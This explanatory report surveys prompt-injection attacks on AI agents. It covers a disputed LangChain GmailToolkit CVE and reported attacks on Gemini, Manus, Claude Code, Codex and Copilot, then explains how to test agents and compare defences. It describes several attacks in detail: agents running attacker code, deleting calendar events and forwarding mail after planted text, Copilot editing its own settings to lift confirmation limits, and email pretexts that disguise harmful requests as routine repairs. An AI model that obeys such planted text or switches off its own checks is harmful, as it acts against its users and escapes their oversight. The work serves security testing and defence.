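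The table shows how much the result depends on the answers. The last three rows use the same formula with different assumptions and are not official scores.

| Assumptions | Exploitability | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA: high damage, scope unchanged | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 |
| Red Hat: low damage, scope changed | 3.89 | 3.73 | 8.3 |
| As CISA, but a user has to do something first | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 |
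| As CISA, but the attack is complex | 2.22 | 5.87 | 8.1 |
| As CISA, but the attacker only reads and sends mail | 3.89 | 4.22 | 8.2 |

Whether the attack requires user action depends on the application. An assistant may wait for a user's request, but an agent that sorts new mail automatically needs nobody to start it. The attack's complexity is also debatable. CVSS treats complexity as low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and a model may ignore a planted email on one run and follow it on the next. However, an attacker can easily send another email if the first one fails.

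The mail-only row scores 8.2, assuming a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability. That is 0.1 below Red Hat's score for running code. Someone who sorts alerts by score would treat the two as equally urgent, even though running code may expose the whole machine rather than just a mailbox.

None of the eight questions covers whether the application contains a code sink. Scorers shouldn't use high complexity to express that condition, because under FIRST's specification they should assume the vulnerable configuration when an attack requires one. FIRST's guidance for software libraries is similarly to score a reasonable worst case, because the scorer can't know how every application will use the library. The 9.8 therefore means roughly "critical, if your application runs what the model writes", but alerts show only the number. An organisation can adjust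 a CVSS score for its own systems, but for an application without a code sink, even a lower score for code execution would be misleading, because the last step of the chain is missing.

*CNNVD-202507-3613 Information* (2025), a mirror of the entry in China's national vulnerability database, repeats the code-execution claim but gives the hazard level as "Low". The same claim is rated critical, high or low depending on where a developer looks it up, and the entries give no reasons that would help a developer choose between the ratings.

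### Two earlier flaws in LangChain's own code

LangChain has had vulnerabilities that make a good comparison because its own software ran whatever code the model wrote.

CVE-2023-29374 concerns LLMMathChain, a component for answering arithmetic questions. Language models were then poor at arithmetic, so the component prompted the model to translate the question into Python, ran the result and returned the answer. An attacker could word the "question" so that the model wrote some other program, which LangChain's code would then run. The CVE record lists versions up to 0.0.131, released on 4 April 2023, as affected. LangChain later replaced the Python execution with NumExpr, a library for evaluating numerical expressions.

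CVE-2023-44467 is about PALChain, a component in LangChain's experimental package that solved word problems by having the model write a short program and then running it. After an earlier report, LangChain had started checking each program for dangerous operations before running it. The check didn't forbid `__import__`, a built-in Python function that loads other modules, so a generated program could load one that gives access to the operating system. The record covers versions before 0.0.306, from October 2023. The fix added `__import__` to the check, but the component still ran model-written programs.

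In both cases, a developer who added only a model to LangChain's component would have an application that could run an attacker's code. This suggests testing such reports by building the smallest application that the supplier's documentation describes, leaving the settings at their defaults, and checking whether the reported effect can occur.

LangChain's source code includes a minimal GmailToolkit application that creates an agent from a chat model and the five mail tools, then asks it to draft a thank-you note for a coffee. Nothing in this agent runs the model's output as code, so the example does not support the code-execution claim. It does support the mail claim, because the agent has a send tool and the example includes no step where a person approves a message.

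The test isn't conclusive without the details of the demonstration. LangChain also publishes a tool that runs Python, in its experimental package. If the reporter combined that tool with GmailToolkit, the developer only put together parts that LangChain supplied, and "user-written code" would overstate the developer's contribution. If the combination came from one of LangChain's own tutorials, the company's case would be much weaker.

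### Framework or developer

LangChain's case starts with the limits of a library: it can't detect what a developer's program does with the model's text, so it can't stop the program from running that text as code. Programmers already accept this for databases. If a web application pastes a visitor's words into a database query and loses its data, they blame the application, not the library that sent the query. CISA filed the Gmail report under "code injection", a category for software that builds code out of outside input. By that definition, the weakness is in whatever part of the application turned an email into a program, and GmailToolkit doesn't do that.

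LangChain also warned developers, in a security note in the toolkit's source, that the tools can read and change data and can send email from the user's account. In the current version of the linked security policy, LangChain tells developers to restrict permissions to what the application needs and to assume that a model may use a credential in any way the credential allows. It also recommends several layers of defence, such as a read-only credential together with a container that isolates the application. A developer who followed all of this advice would have put the code sink in a container, and the planted email would have done much less damage.

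But the advice doesn't describe the attack. In all three of the policy's example scenarios, a user asks the agent to do something harmful, such as deleting files or dropping a database table. LangChain never mentions instructions that arrive in a stranger's email. The note in the toolkit also warns about what the tools can do to the mailbox, but not that text in an email can control how the agent uses them. A developer who trusts their users could read both and reasonably conclude there was little risk.

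The toolkit's default permissions also give the reporter a good argument. LangChain's policy recommends narrow permissions and read-only credentials, but the toolkit defaults to full mailbox access. Google's *GmailScopes* includes a narrower permission, `GMAIL_MODIFY`, described as "Read, compose, and send emails". It covers all five tools but doesn't allow permanent deletion. The policy tells developers to assume a model will use every permission it has, so by LangChain's reasoning, anyone who accepts the default should plan for an agent that deletes the entire mailbox.

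The comparison with databases also has a weakness, because LangChain can't offer a separate input for email text as databases do for values. A programmer who doesn't use the database's separate input can fairly be blamed, but even developers who read the policy carefully can only limit what happens when the model follows a stranger's text.

This objection is strong against the mail claim but much weaker against the code-execution claim. An email assistant has to read email, but a developer can choose not to run the model's output, or can run it in isolation. On the available evidence, LangChain is right that the application is responsible for the code execution, and the reporter is right that the toolkit lets a stranger's email trigger too much. The record would have been more accurate and harder to dispute if it had described forwarded mail and an overly broad default.

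LangChain might still not have counted it as a vulnerability. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in February 2026, always excludes issues that affect only LangChain's users "without a LangChain-controlled vulnerability". It usually excludes prompt injection too, unless the reporter demonstrates that an attacker can exploit it. It is arguable whether a default that makes misuse easier is "LangChain-controlled", because LangChain sets the default but developers can change it.

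Another rule in the disclosure policy helps to explain the gap between the scores and the supplier's reaction. LangChain bases severity for its open-source code on realistic impact in common deployments and disregards theoretical worst cases, while FIRST asks scorers to assume a reasonable worst case for libraries. CISA and LangChain could therefore agree on every technical fact about GmailToolkit and still disagree about how serious the report is. The policy also excludes langchain-experimental as a non-production repository, so someone who reported the PALChain flaw today might get no further than the GmailToolkit reporter did, even though the code sink was in LangChain's own code.

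### What a patch could have changed

The user on LangChain's forum asked for a tentative release date for a fix. LLMMathChain did get a release with a fix, but it is hard to say what one for GmailToolkit would contain.

LangChain could have replaced the default permission with `GMAIL_MODIFY`. That would have removed the ability to delete mail permanently and left all five tools working, though some existing users would have had to sign in again. In an application with a code sink, a planted email could still lead to a script that stole the access token and used it to read and send mail.

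A stricter patch would make read-only access the default and have developers request the send and draft tools separately. This would break existing applications that send mail, and LangChain might reasonably hesitate to do that over a disputed report. Developers whose users dictate replies would also switch sending back on. LangChain could instead have changed the send tool so that a person must approve the recipient and text before an email is sent. Either change would address the claim about mail but would not affect other parts of the application that execute code.

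The description on the forum gives "insufficient input validation" as the cause, which suggests that the toolkit should have checked incoming messages, but it isn't clear what the check would look for. A program that expects a date can reject anything that isn't one, but a request to forward a document is a valid, ordinary email. LangChain could wrap each message in a warning that an outsider wrote it, but the model could still follow instructions in the message.

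Better documentation would have been the easiest change. LangChain could have added a sentence to the toolkit's security note explaining that incoming mail may contain instructions aimed at the model, and that nobody should combine the toolkit with anything that runs code, the combination in dispute, unless that code is isolated. This would have protected only developers who read it, but it would not have broken any applications.

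LangChain is winding down langchain-community, according to the package's 2026 page, so developers who still use that copy of the toolkit may not get further changes.

Someone who receives an alert for this CVE should first check whether the application loads GmailToolkit, since the package that Red Hat names doesn't contain it. If it does, they need to search the application for anything that runs the model's output, including functions that evaluate formulas or templates. An application with such a function deserves the urgency of a 9.8 severity score, and its developer can remove or isolate the function without waiting for LangChain. If there is no such function, they can close the code-execution alert with a note explaining why. They should then open another for the send tool and the full-access credential, because a stranger's email can still influence how the model uses both.

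## The same pattern in calendars, code repositories and other read channels

The GmailToolkit report would be easier to judge if the public record included five facts: what the user asked the agent to read, who could write to that source, which tool the agent used, what happened as a result, and what anyone changed afterwards. Researchers have reported most of these facts for four other cases, all involving finished products rather than a library. Gemini is Google's assistant, and Manus is a general-purpose agent that can connect to a user's Gmail. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can run commands on a developer's machine. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside an editor.

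| Agent | Asked to read | Who could write there | Tool that acted | Effect | Changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (2025) | Calendar, email or shared files | Anyone who could send an invitation or email, or share a file | Calendar, smart-home and app controls | Deleted events, opened windows, live video | Google added confirmations, link checks and injection detectors |
| Manus (2026) | A Gmail inbox | Anyone who knew the address | Code execution on a server | Test code ran, and the warning came afterwards | The technique no longer works |
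| Claude Code and Codex (2026) | A third-party code library | Its maintainers, or anyone who had compromised it | Shell commands | The attacker's program ran on the user's machine | No patch, only advice to change how people use the agents |
| Copilot (2025) | A coding project and outside text | Anyone whose text reached the session | File editing, then commands | Code ran on the developer's machine | Microsoft released a fix, and later a second one |

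### Gemini and the meeting title

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. When the victim later asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, the title enters the context with the rest of the calendar, and the model may follow the instructions. In one scenario, Gemini deleted events from the calendar of a user who had only asked what was on it.

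A calendar title could also trigger tools unrelated to calendars. Gemini uses one model to plan a task and pass the steps to narrower agents for services such as Gmail, Google Drive and Google Home. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 14 scenarios and grouped their threats into five classes. Planted text could distort the current conversation, such as by inserting spam or phishing links, or corrupt the memory that Gemini keeps between sessions. It could misuse a tool, as with the deleted events, or start a different agent, such as the one that controls home appliances. It could also open other apps on the phone, which let the researchers stream video of the user through Zoom and find the user's location through the web browser.

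Nassi and colleagues rated these threats by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a car security standard. Each threat gets an impact rating and a likelihood rating. The impact rating is the worst of the threat's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. The likelihood rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. The six scores cover the equipment and expertise the attacker needs, how often an opportunity arises, what the attacker must know, how long preparation takes, and what the user has to do.

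Suppose an attacker needs a laptop (3) and no special skill (3), can attack at any time (3), must know the victim's email address (2), can prepare in a day (3), and relies on an everyday question about meetings (2). These scores average about 2.67, and the scheme counts anything from 2.4 upwards as "very likely". The risk then depends only on the impact. A deleted meeting is easy to reschedule, so the impact is minor and the risk is medium. The risk is high for switching on a boiler, very high for opening a window, because a burglar could use it, and critical for live video of the user.

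This method rated 73% of the threats high to critical. None of the six scores measures how often the model follows the planted text, so the percentage doesn't show how often attacks succeed. An attack that works once in fifty tries gets the same likelihood score as one that works every time. The percentage also depends on which threats the researchers chose to list. But the study does show that such attacks take little effort to prepare and that some have serious effects.

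Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of all 14 scenarios. Google said it had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. The researchers said that when they ran their tests, the protections Google had described publicly were either ineffective or not yet deployed. They estimate that mitigations could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google bases its confidence on internal testing.

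### Manus and the late warning

In October 2026, the security research team Salt Labs reported that an email could make Manus run code. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the team first sent a message with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to Manus. Manus told the user that the message was malicious, but Salt Labs concluded that the agent had already been trying to follow the instructions when a security mechanism stopped it.

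The security mechanism missed a later email, and Manus ran JavaScript from it on a server, warning the user only afterwards. The code was a harmless test statement, and the published account does not show what a real attacker could have reached from that server.

The mail connection and the code runner belonged to the same product, so there is little room to argue about whose code ran the email, unlike in the GmailToolkit dispute. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it is no longer exploitable. But blocking this one technique would not by itself stop Manus from running code before it has finished checking that code. A warning after the code has run can help only with the clean-up.

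An earlier demonstration against Manus used a different tool. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, a 2025 post on a security blog, describes a tool that could open part of the agent's machine to the internet without human approval. Planted text led Manus to expose the code editor running on that machine and share its address and password. This tool and the code runner need separate fixes, because securing one would not stop an attack that uses the other.

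### Coding agents asked to check a library

Developers use coding agents to look for security holes in other people's code, so the agents have to read text that an attacker may have written. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, demonstrated an attack that exploits this. They added files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked Claude Code and Codex to test its security. The copy's documentation recommended a script as a routine check. The agents ran the script, which started the attacker's program on the user's machine.

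Both agents were in an optional mode in which an AI classifier decides which commands can run without the user's approval. In each case, the agent and the classifier misjudged whether running the script was safe, treating it as an ordinary part of the review.

The mistake was also reasonable in one respect, because a request for security testing can include running a project's own checks. The planted text only had to suggest a way to reach the user's goal, not give the agent a new one. This makes the overreach harder to spot than in the Gemini case, where deleting meetings had nothing to do with the question. Someone reading the log would see an agent running a security script during a security review. But the user wanted to know whether the code was safe, and running an unknown program from it exposes them to the danger they were asking about.

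Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked without changes on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files were not part of the published library but ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained planted instructions, neither model found any. The AI Now Institute says that the attack succeeded "numerous times" but gives no count of attempts or failures, so it is unclear how often the attack works or which model resists it best.

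There is no patch. The researchers contacted both vendors, although the demonstration fell outside their disclosure policies. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the software versions in the report are only the ones the researchers tested, so upgrading past them does not provide protection.

The AI Now Institute concludes that no fix to the model can solve the problem and that organisations should not use agents in cyber defence or critical infrastructure. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI agrees that a model update won't fix it but rejects the wider conclusion. He blames a particular design that puts untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment in one process, guarded only by a classifier.

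Mahammadli's reading fits the evidence better. The experiment is good evidence that a classifier alone is not enough, but it didn't test an agent isolated from anything valuable. The AI Now Institute replies that isolation can fail too, and cites two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it can run commands. That is a fair warning, but the researchers didn't try to break out of a sandbox themselves.

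An attacker may also be able to reach an agent through public GitHub issues, the pages where users report bugs. Many public projects let anyone with a GitHub account open an issue, whereas tampering with a library's files requires a maintainer's cooperation or a stolen account. SC Media describes a demonstration by Novee Security, reported in August 2026, in which instructions hidden in an issue could lead Claude Code to run commands on a project's automated build machine. Those commands might expose access tokens and let the attacker change the repository. The researchers also found flaws in Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

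### Copilot and its own settings

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an attack on Copilot in the editor VS Code that began with file writing, a tool that seems less dangerous than a shell. Copilot could write to files in the developer's project, including one with settings that controlled what it could do without asking. Planted text led Copilot to change those settings, after which it could run commands on the developer's machine.

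The general fault was that the agent could rewrite its own limits. This is a case of stored text that a more trusted process, here the editor, later reads. The edit let the agent do something much more powerful than change a file, though a reviewer who saw "write a project file" in a list of tool pairs might consider it a modest effect that a developer can always undo. Embrace The Red therefore recommends that any security review check whether an agent can modify its own configuration.

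The public record, CVE-2025-53773, is in better order than the one for GmailToolkit. It has a fix, and nobody has tagged it as disputed. MITRE publishes the answers behind its severity score, which describe a local attack that requires some action by the user. Put through the same CVSS formula as the GmailToolkit claim, they give:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.83 for exploitability

With the maximum impact of 5.87, the total is about 7.71, which rounds up to 7.8. CISA gave the GmailToolkit claim 9.8 for the same damage. The scores differ only because an attack through planted text was treated as remote and automatic in the 9.8 score, and as local and dependent on a user in the 7.8 score. Either reading can be defended, so the scores don't reliably show which flaw is worse.

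GCVE, another vulnerability database, reproduces an entry that lists Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a different program from VS Code, so a VS Code user can't use that range to tell whether they have the fix.

Intruder reproduces a social media post from 27 November 2025 in which a researcher claims to have bypassed the first fix, and says that Microsoft had released another fix under a new number, CVE-2025-64660. A developer who closed the original alert in August would have had to notice the second record to learn of the new fix.

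According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found that Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant of the models he tested in Copilot, but that he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that Copilot still needed to ask users to confirm its actions. That model is now several generations old. The Copilot flaw shows that confirmation helps only as long as the agent can't switch it off.

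### What differs between the cases

These attacks differ most in the access the attacker needs. Anyone who knew an email address could attack Gemini and Manus, and the victim had no practical way to stop the message from arriving. The attack on the coding agents needed control of some of the library's files, which is harder to get, but one altered library could reach everyone who asks an agent to review it. A developer who listed only web pages and emails as inputs would miss browser extensions. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes research by Manifold Security in which another extension could hijack Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and have it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

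The protections also failed in different ways. Manus's check produced its warning too late, the coding agents' check ran in time but gave the wrong result, and Copilot could turn its protection off. These faults need different fixes, so when a vendor says it has "added safeguards", readers learn little unless the vendor also says whether the safeguards run before the effect and whether the agent can alter them.

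Three of the four cases ended in code execution or could do so, but an agent can do serious harm without it. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes an email assistant whose user asked for a summary of recent mail. A planted message led it to send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial and medical ones, to an attacker's online form through a request to load an image. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity used an agent's ability to read Gmail to take over Slack and X accounts the agent had no credentials for. Zenity requested a login or password reset and had the agent watch the mailbox for the verification code.

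Vendors reacted differently to these reports. Superhuman treated its leak as a high-priority incident and fixed it. Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and they were classified as "informative". The AI Now Institute's demonstration was out of scope for both vendors. The lack of a CVE number or a patch is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe, because the vendor may simply regard planted instructions as a known limitation of its models.

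### Attacks in use

All four main cases are demonstrations by researchers. The Hacker News found no reports of anyone using the AI Now Institute's technique in a real attack. CISA recorded exploitation of the Copilot flaw as "none" on 13 August 2025, but that was within about a day of the record's publication, so it can't rule out later attacks.

However, people do plant instructions for coding agents. In 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added text telling AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The AI Now Institute says that Claude Code detected and stopped this instruction but that other agents did not. The destructive prompt in Amazon's Q coding assistant is another case. The AI Now Institute also points to recent attacks on the PyTorch Lightning library and on more than 5,500 GitHub repositories. These attacks show that attackers can get malicious material into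 code that other people trust, which is the hard part of the geopy scenario, but they are not evidence that the attackers wrote instructions for agents.

The best data on prevalence comes from the April 2026 search of the public web by Khodayari and colleagues. They found planted instructions on 285 of 24.8 million hosts, or roughly one in 87,000, which is about the same as the rate per page. To study what the instructions were for, they added results from two search engines that scan internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

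Most of the injections had little to do with taking over an agent's tools. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 to manipulate reputations, for instance by telling a model to treat the page as the authoritative source on a topic. Others were disruptive. The most widespread template was a request for random numbers, and another, found on 1,018 hosts, was an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase forever. None of the ten most common templates included a request to send private data or run code. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, so a person looking at the page would not have seen them.

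Only 220 of the 12,075 injections in the web crawl, or 1.8%, were in comments and other user posts. Another 17.6% were in content that third parties had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Injections like those in the Gemini and Manus cases, where a stranger writes into someone else's space, were therefore a small part of what the study found.

But the study could easily have missed the attacks that matter most here. Many of the phrases Khodayari and colleagues searched for were variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions, which probably helps explain why 99% of the injections they confirmed tried to override the model's task directly. The note in the geopy documentation contained no such phrase and looked like ordinary advice to developers. The search also covered only public pages, but an attacker who wants one person's mail will write to that person's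 inbox, which a web crawler can't read.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment that invited strangers to email an agent and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the file never leaked. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short set of rules against revealing credentials or running code on the basis of an email.

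The true success rate would probably be below one in 2,000 if those had been 6,000 independent attempts of equal quality, but they weren't. Irarrázaval at first had the agent process emails in batches, so an obvious attack made it suspicious of the messages that followed, and after about 500 emails it noted in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. He had also told it not to reply to emails, although it could. An assistant that has to answer strangers would have a harder task. The participants were also requesting something the agent's rules expressly forbade, while the request in the geopy attack, which worked on the newer Opus 4.8, looked like part of the job.

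## Measuring how often an agent oversteps, with and without an attacker

More than 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of one assistant, while a single email made Manus run code. Both results can be right, because the agents had different tools and rules and faced different attackers. Developers therefore have to measure how often their own agent oversteps, since they can't look up the rate.

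### A test on a copy of the agent

The test runs on a copy of the agent with the same model version, instructions, tools and approval settings as the real one. The copy connects only to accounts that the tester created, and its mailbox holds invented messages, including some that look worth stealing. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested email agents with this kind of set-up in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*. They controlled both the mailbox under attack and the address that would receive the stolen data, so a successful attack harmed nobody.

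Each pair of read channel and effect on the list is a test case. The tester plants text in the channel meant to trigger a harmless version of the effect, which serves as a marker. Each run needs its own random code so the tester can trace a marker back to the message that caused it.

| Effect | Harmless marker | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Send mail | A message with the code, sent to a second test account | The second account's inbox |
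| Create a draft | A draft containing the code | The drafts folder |
| Delete mail | The loss of one decoy message | The mailbox |
| Make a web request | A request with the code in its address | The log of a server the tester runs |
| Run code | An empty file named after the code | A throwaway folder on the test machine |

The tester should decide what counts as success before the first run, and then check the inbox, folder or log rather than rely on the agent's own account, because a model can report sending a message that never left or fail to mention one that did. In the data-theft tests by Wu and colleagues, the agent had to find billing records containing a marker string and send a copy to an account the researchers controlled. In their tests of false summaries, the harm is the text the user sees, so they compared the agent's answer with a fixed sentence instead.

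An attack can fail even when the agent doesn't resist it. Wu and colleagues sorted 127 failures from their main experiment by cause. In 12 cases a tool was unavailable or the framework crashed, and in nine the agent called the wrong tool or filled in the wrong details. In another 16 the agent carried out part of the attacker's plan, which is overreach even though the intended effect never occurred. In 12 more it asked for confirmation or further authorisation, so the outcome would have depended on the user.

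It therefore helps to record how far each attack got: whether the planted text entered the context, whether the model wrote the call, and whether the call had the intended effect. The tester should also run a few trials in which the user openly asks for the marker effect. If the agent can't send the message even then, its failure to send one for an attacker doesn't show that it resisted the attack.

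Other runs should contain no planted text. Suppose the agent sends an unrequested message in 12 of 200 runs with planted text and in 2 of 200 without it. The planted text probably accounts for about 10 of the 12, since about 2 would have happened anyway. The clean runs also show whether the agent still does its job, which matters because an agent that refuses every request would score perfectly against attacks.

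Between runs, the tester has to restore the mailbox and erase any notes the agent has saved. Otherwise traces of one attack can alert the agent to the next, as happened in Irarrázaval's public experiment. If the agent polls a live mailbox, the time between emails also matters. In an earlier version of their study, Wu and colleagues waited five minutes between emails so that the agent could finish with one before the next arrived.

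Testers need to repeat the whole set after every change of model, tool, tool description or standing instructions, because a new tool creates new pairs and a new model may follow text that the old one ignored. Small samples will miss many of the resulting changes in behavior. If an upgrade doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, a tester with 100 runs per version would expect five successes before and ten after, a gap that chance alone often produces. With 1,000 runs per version, the expected counts are 50 and 100, and chance is unlikely to explain that gap.

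### What the counts can support

Let *p* be the chance that one planted message succeeds. If messages are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that resists 95% of an attacker's messages will probably fail at least once if the attacker sends 20. If each message succeeds or fails independently, the probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A test with no successes needs similar care. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the tester can't confidently rule out a true rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 independent messages has a 63% chance of at least one success. The upper limit on the true rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

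Both calculations assume that every message has the same chance of success and that no outcome affects another, which is rarely true of planted messages. Suppose the average is 5% because one text in 20 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks a text at random and sends it 20 times has a 5% chance of success, because repeating it adds nothing. An attacker who has already found the text that works has a 100% chance. The 64% figure is wrong in both cases.

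The same problem makes a test smaller than it looks. A tester might reach 300 trials by writing 30 texts and sending each one ten times, but runs of the same text tend to turn out the same way. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters:

Effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of runs per text and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same text. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials carry about as much information as 300 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 55 independent ones. Zero successes would then be compatible with a true rate of about 5%, five times the earlier limit. The tester usually won't know ρ, but can easily write more texts and run each one fewer times. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals don't account for clustering by text.

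### Old attack text and text written for email

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues made 480 attack attempts with their own method, five for each combination of six models, four agent frameworks and four goals. The goals were to send private billing records to the attacker, send a phishing message to one of the user's contacts, show the user a false summary, and clutter the mailbox with drafts.

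Older attack templates, which tell the model outright to abandon its task and do something else, succeeded between 4.58% and 8.13% of the time. The paper's own attack succeeded in 353 of 480 attempts (73.54%), and the strongest of the other methods tested reached 33.13%.

The difference is in how the planted text presents the request. An order to forward private mail to a stranger conflicts with what the user asked for and looks harmful, so models usually ignore it. Wu and colleagues instead wrote emails that falsely reported a technical fault in the mailbox and presented the attacker's goal as the repair. This made the harmful action look like part of the job, much like the "security check" in the geopy attack. When the researchers removed the false report from the data-theft emails, successes against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 12 out of 20 to two.

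Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the most resistant model overall, with attacks succeeding 57.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least resistant, at 85%. Most of the six models now have successors, so the exact rates are probably more out of date than the gap between old and tailored text. Sending phishing mail was the hardest goal for attackers (67.5%) and showing a false summary was the easiest (79.17%), perhaps because models are more careful with outgoing messages than with answers to their own users.

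### Finished applications

Wu and colleagues then attacked 63 email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and AI software. They started with 104 candidates and kept those that could complete an email task with a test mailbox. Some were more than hobby projects. Fifty had both an official website or documentation and a history of published versions, and 41 had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, although stars measure attention rather than use.

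In every test, the researchers tried to steal invented private data. They tested all 63 applications on Gmail with each of the six models (378 combinations), then compatible applications on ten mail services with GPT-5.2 (492 combinations). They kept trying until they succeeded, which they eventually did in all 870 cases. The 63 applications tested on Gmail with GPT-5.2 appear in both counts, so there seem to be 807 different combinations.

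The researchers kept trying until an attack worked, so a result of 870 out of 870 doesn't mean the same thing as a 100% success rate in the earlier experiment. The average number of attempts is more informative. It was 1.84 across models and 1.89 across mail services, so an attacker would typically need about two emails.

These attempts also illustrate why independence is doubtful. With GPT-5.2 on Gmail, the average was 1.92 attempts, and the attack succeeded against most applications on the second attempt. If each attempt had been independent with the same chance of working, that average would imply success against about half of the applications on the first attempt and only a quarter on the second. Differences between applications would spread the results out further. The second attempt must have been better than the first, possibly because the researchers' software generates new text instead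 of resending the old.

### Whether CVE-2025-46059 is one of theirs

Wu and colleagues reported the problem to 67 vendors, the makers of the 63 applications and four frameworks. Twenty-two acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four frameworks, and the reports led to 16 CVE IDs. The researchers are withholding those IDs while the flaws remain unfixed, so readers can't confirm whether they include CVE-2025-46059, which would bear on the GmailToolkit dispute.

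Wu and colleagues list LangChain's version as 0.3.51, the same number as in MITRE's record. Both sources seem to use langchain-core's version number for LangChain as a whole, which suggests a connection. But this is weak evidence, because anyone who installed LangChain in the first half of April 2025 could have done the same.

Even if the CVE is one of theirs, the study supports only the claim about mail, because all four goals concern the mailbox or the answer the user sees, and none involves running code. The evidence for the mail claim is strong, though. In the main experiment, 87 of the 120 attacks on LangChain agents succeeded. The earlier version of the study used Gmail with 12 older models, almost certainly through GmailToolkit. In that version, planted emails made LangChain agents send a message in 67 of 120 attempts, create a draft in 73 and run an unrequested search in 92.

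LangChain's acknowledgement doesn't contradict its dispute of the CVE, which concerns only code execution.

### The same attacks against eleven defences

Wu and colleagues repeated the 480 attacks with each of eleven defences in place.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 480 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 353 | 73.54% |
| Warnings, repeated instructions or labels around the email (four methods) | 342 to 350 | 71.25% to 72.92% |
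| An instruction not to act on mailbox faults reported in emails | 291 | 60.63% |
| A second model that screens the email (three methods) | 334 to 341 | 69.58% to 71.04% |
| AlignmentCheck, which compares the agent's planned action with the user's goal | 180 | 37.50% |
| Progent, which limits tools and their inputs to the user's task | 128 | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard, which checks the reported fault with the mail service and the action against the user's task | 0 | 0% |

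Chance could explain the small differences made by the four general methods that only change the text around the email. All four results fall within the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with no defence, which runs from 69.42% to 77.29%. Screening by a second model did hardly better. A screening model can detect that an email reports a full mailbox, but it cannot check whether the mailbox is full, and genuine mail servers send such notices too.

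Defences that act on the tool call did much better, but Progent let through more than a quarter of the attacks. Even an assistant limited that strictly might be unsuitable for a mailbox that strangers can write to as often as they like.

EmailStateGuard's zero needs the most careful reading because Wu and colleagues built the guard themselves, and it checks the claim their attack depends on. An attacker who knew about the guard would drop the false fault report and look for another pretext. The guard's check on the recipient and the action might still stop that attack, but these 480 trials don't include it. Wu and colleagues put the upper limit of the true rate at 0.79%, using a slightly more cautious formula than the one above. That limit applies only to attacks of the same kind and doesn't account for clustering.

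### Whether the agent ever reads the message

In examples from the study by Wu and colleagues, the user asks the agent to check or summarise the latest email, which comes from the attacker. These examples are realistic for an assistant that processes every new message. Many agents instead search a large archive and read only the few documents that best match the user's question, so they may never read a planted email.

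Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, studied this step separately. In systems of this type, an embedding model turns the user's question and each stored document into a list of numbers. The software then compares the lists and hands the closest matches, often the top five, to the language model. The attacker's success rate is therefore a product:

Overall rate = chance of retrieval × chance that the model acts on what it retrieves

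A tester who puts the planted text directly into the context measures only how often the agent obeys planted text it reads. If an agent retrieves only one in 100 planted emails and obeys 80% of those it reads, it obeys 0.8% of all planted emails.

Chang and colleagues first planted ordinary attack text in 11 standard document collections on subjects such as news, finance and scientific abstracts. Searches using natural questions never retrieved it. This suggests that many published attack rates overstate the danger to an agent that searches an archive.

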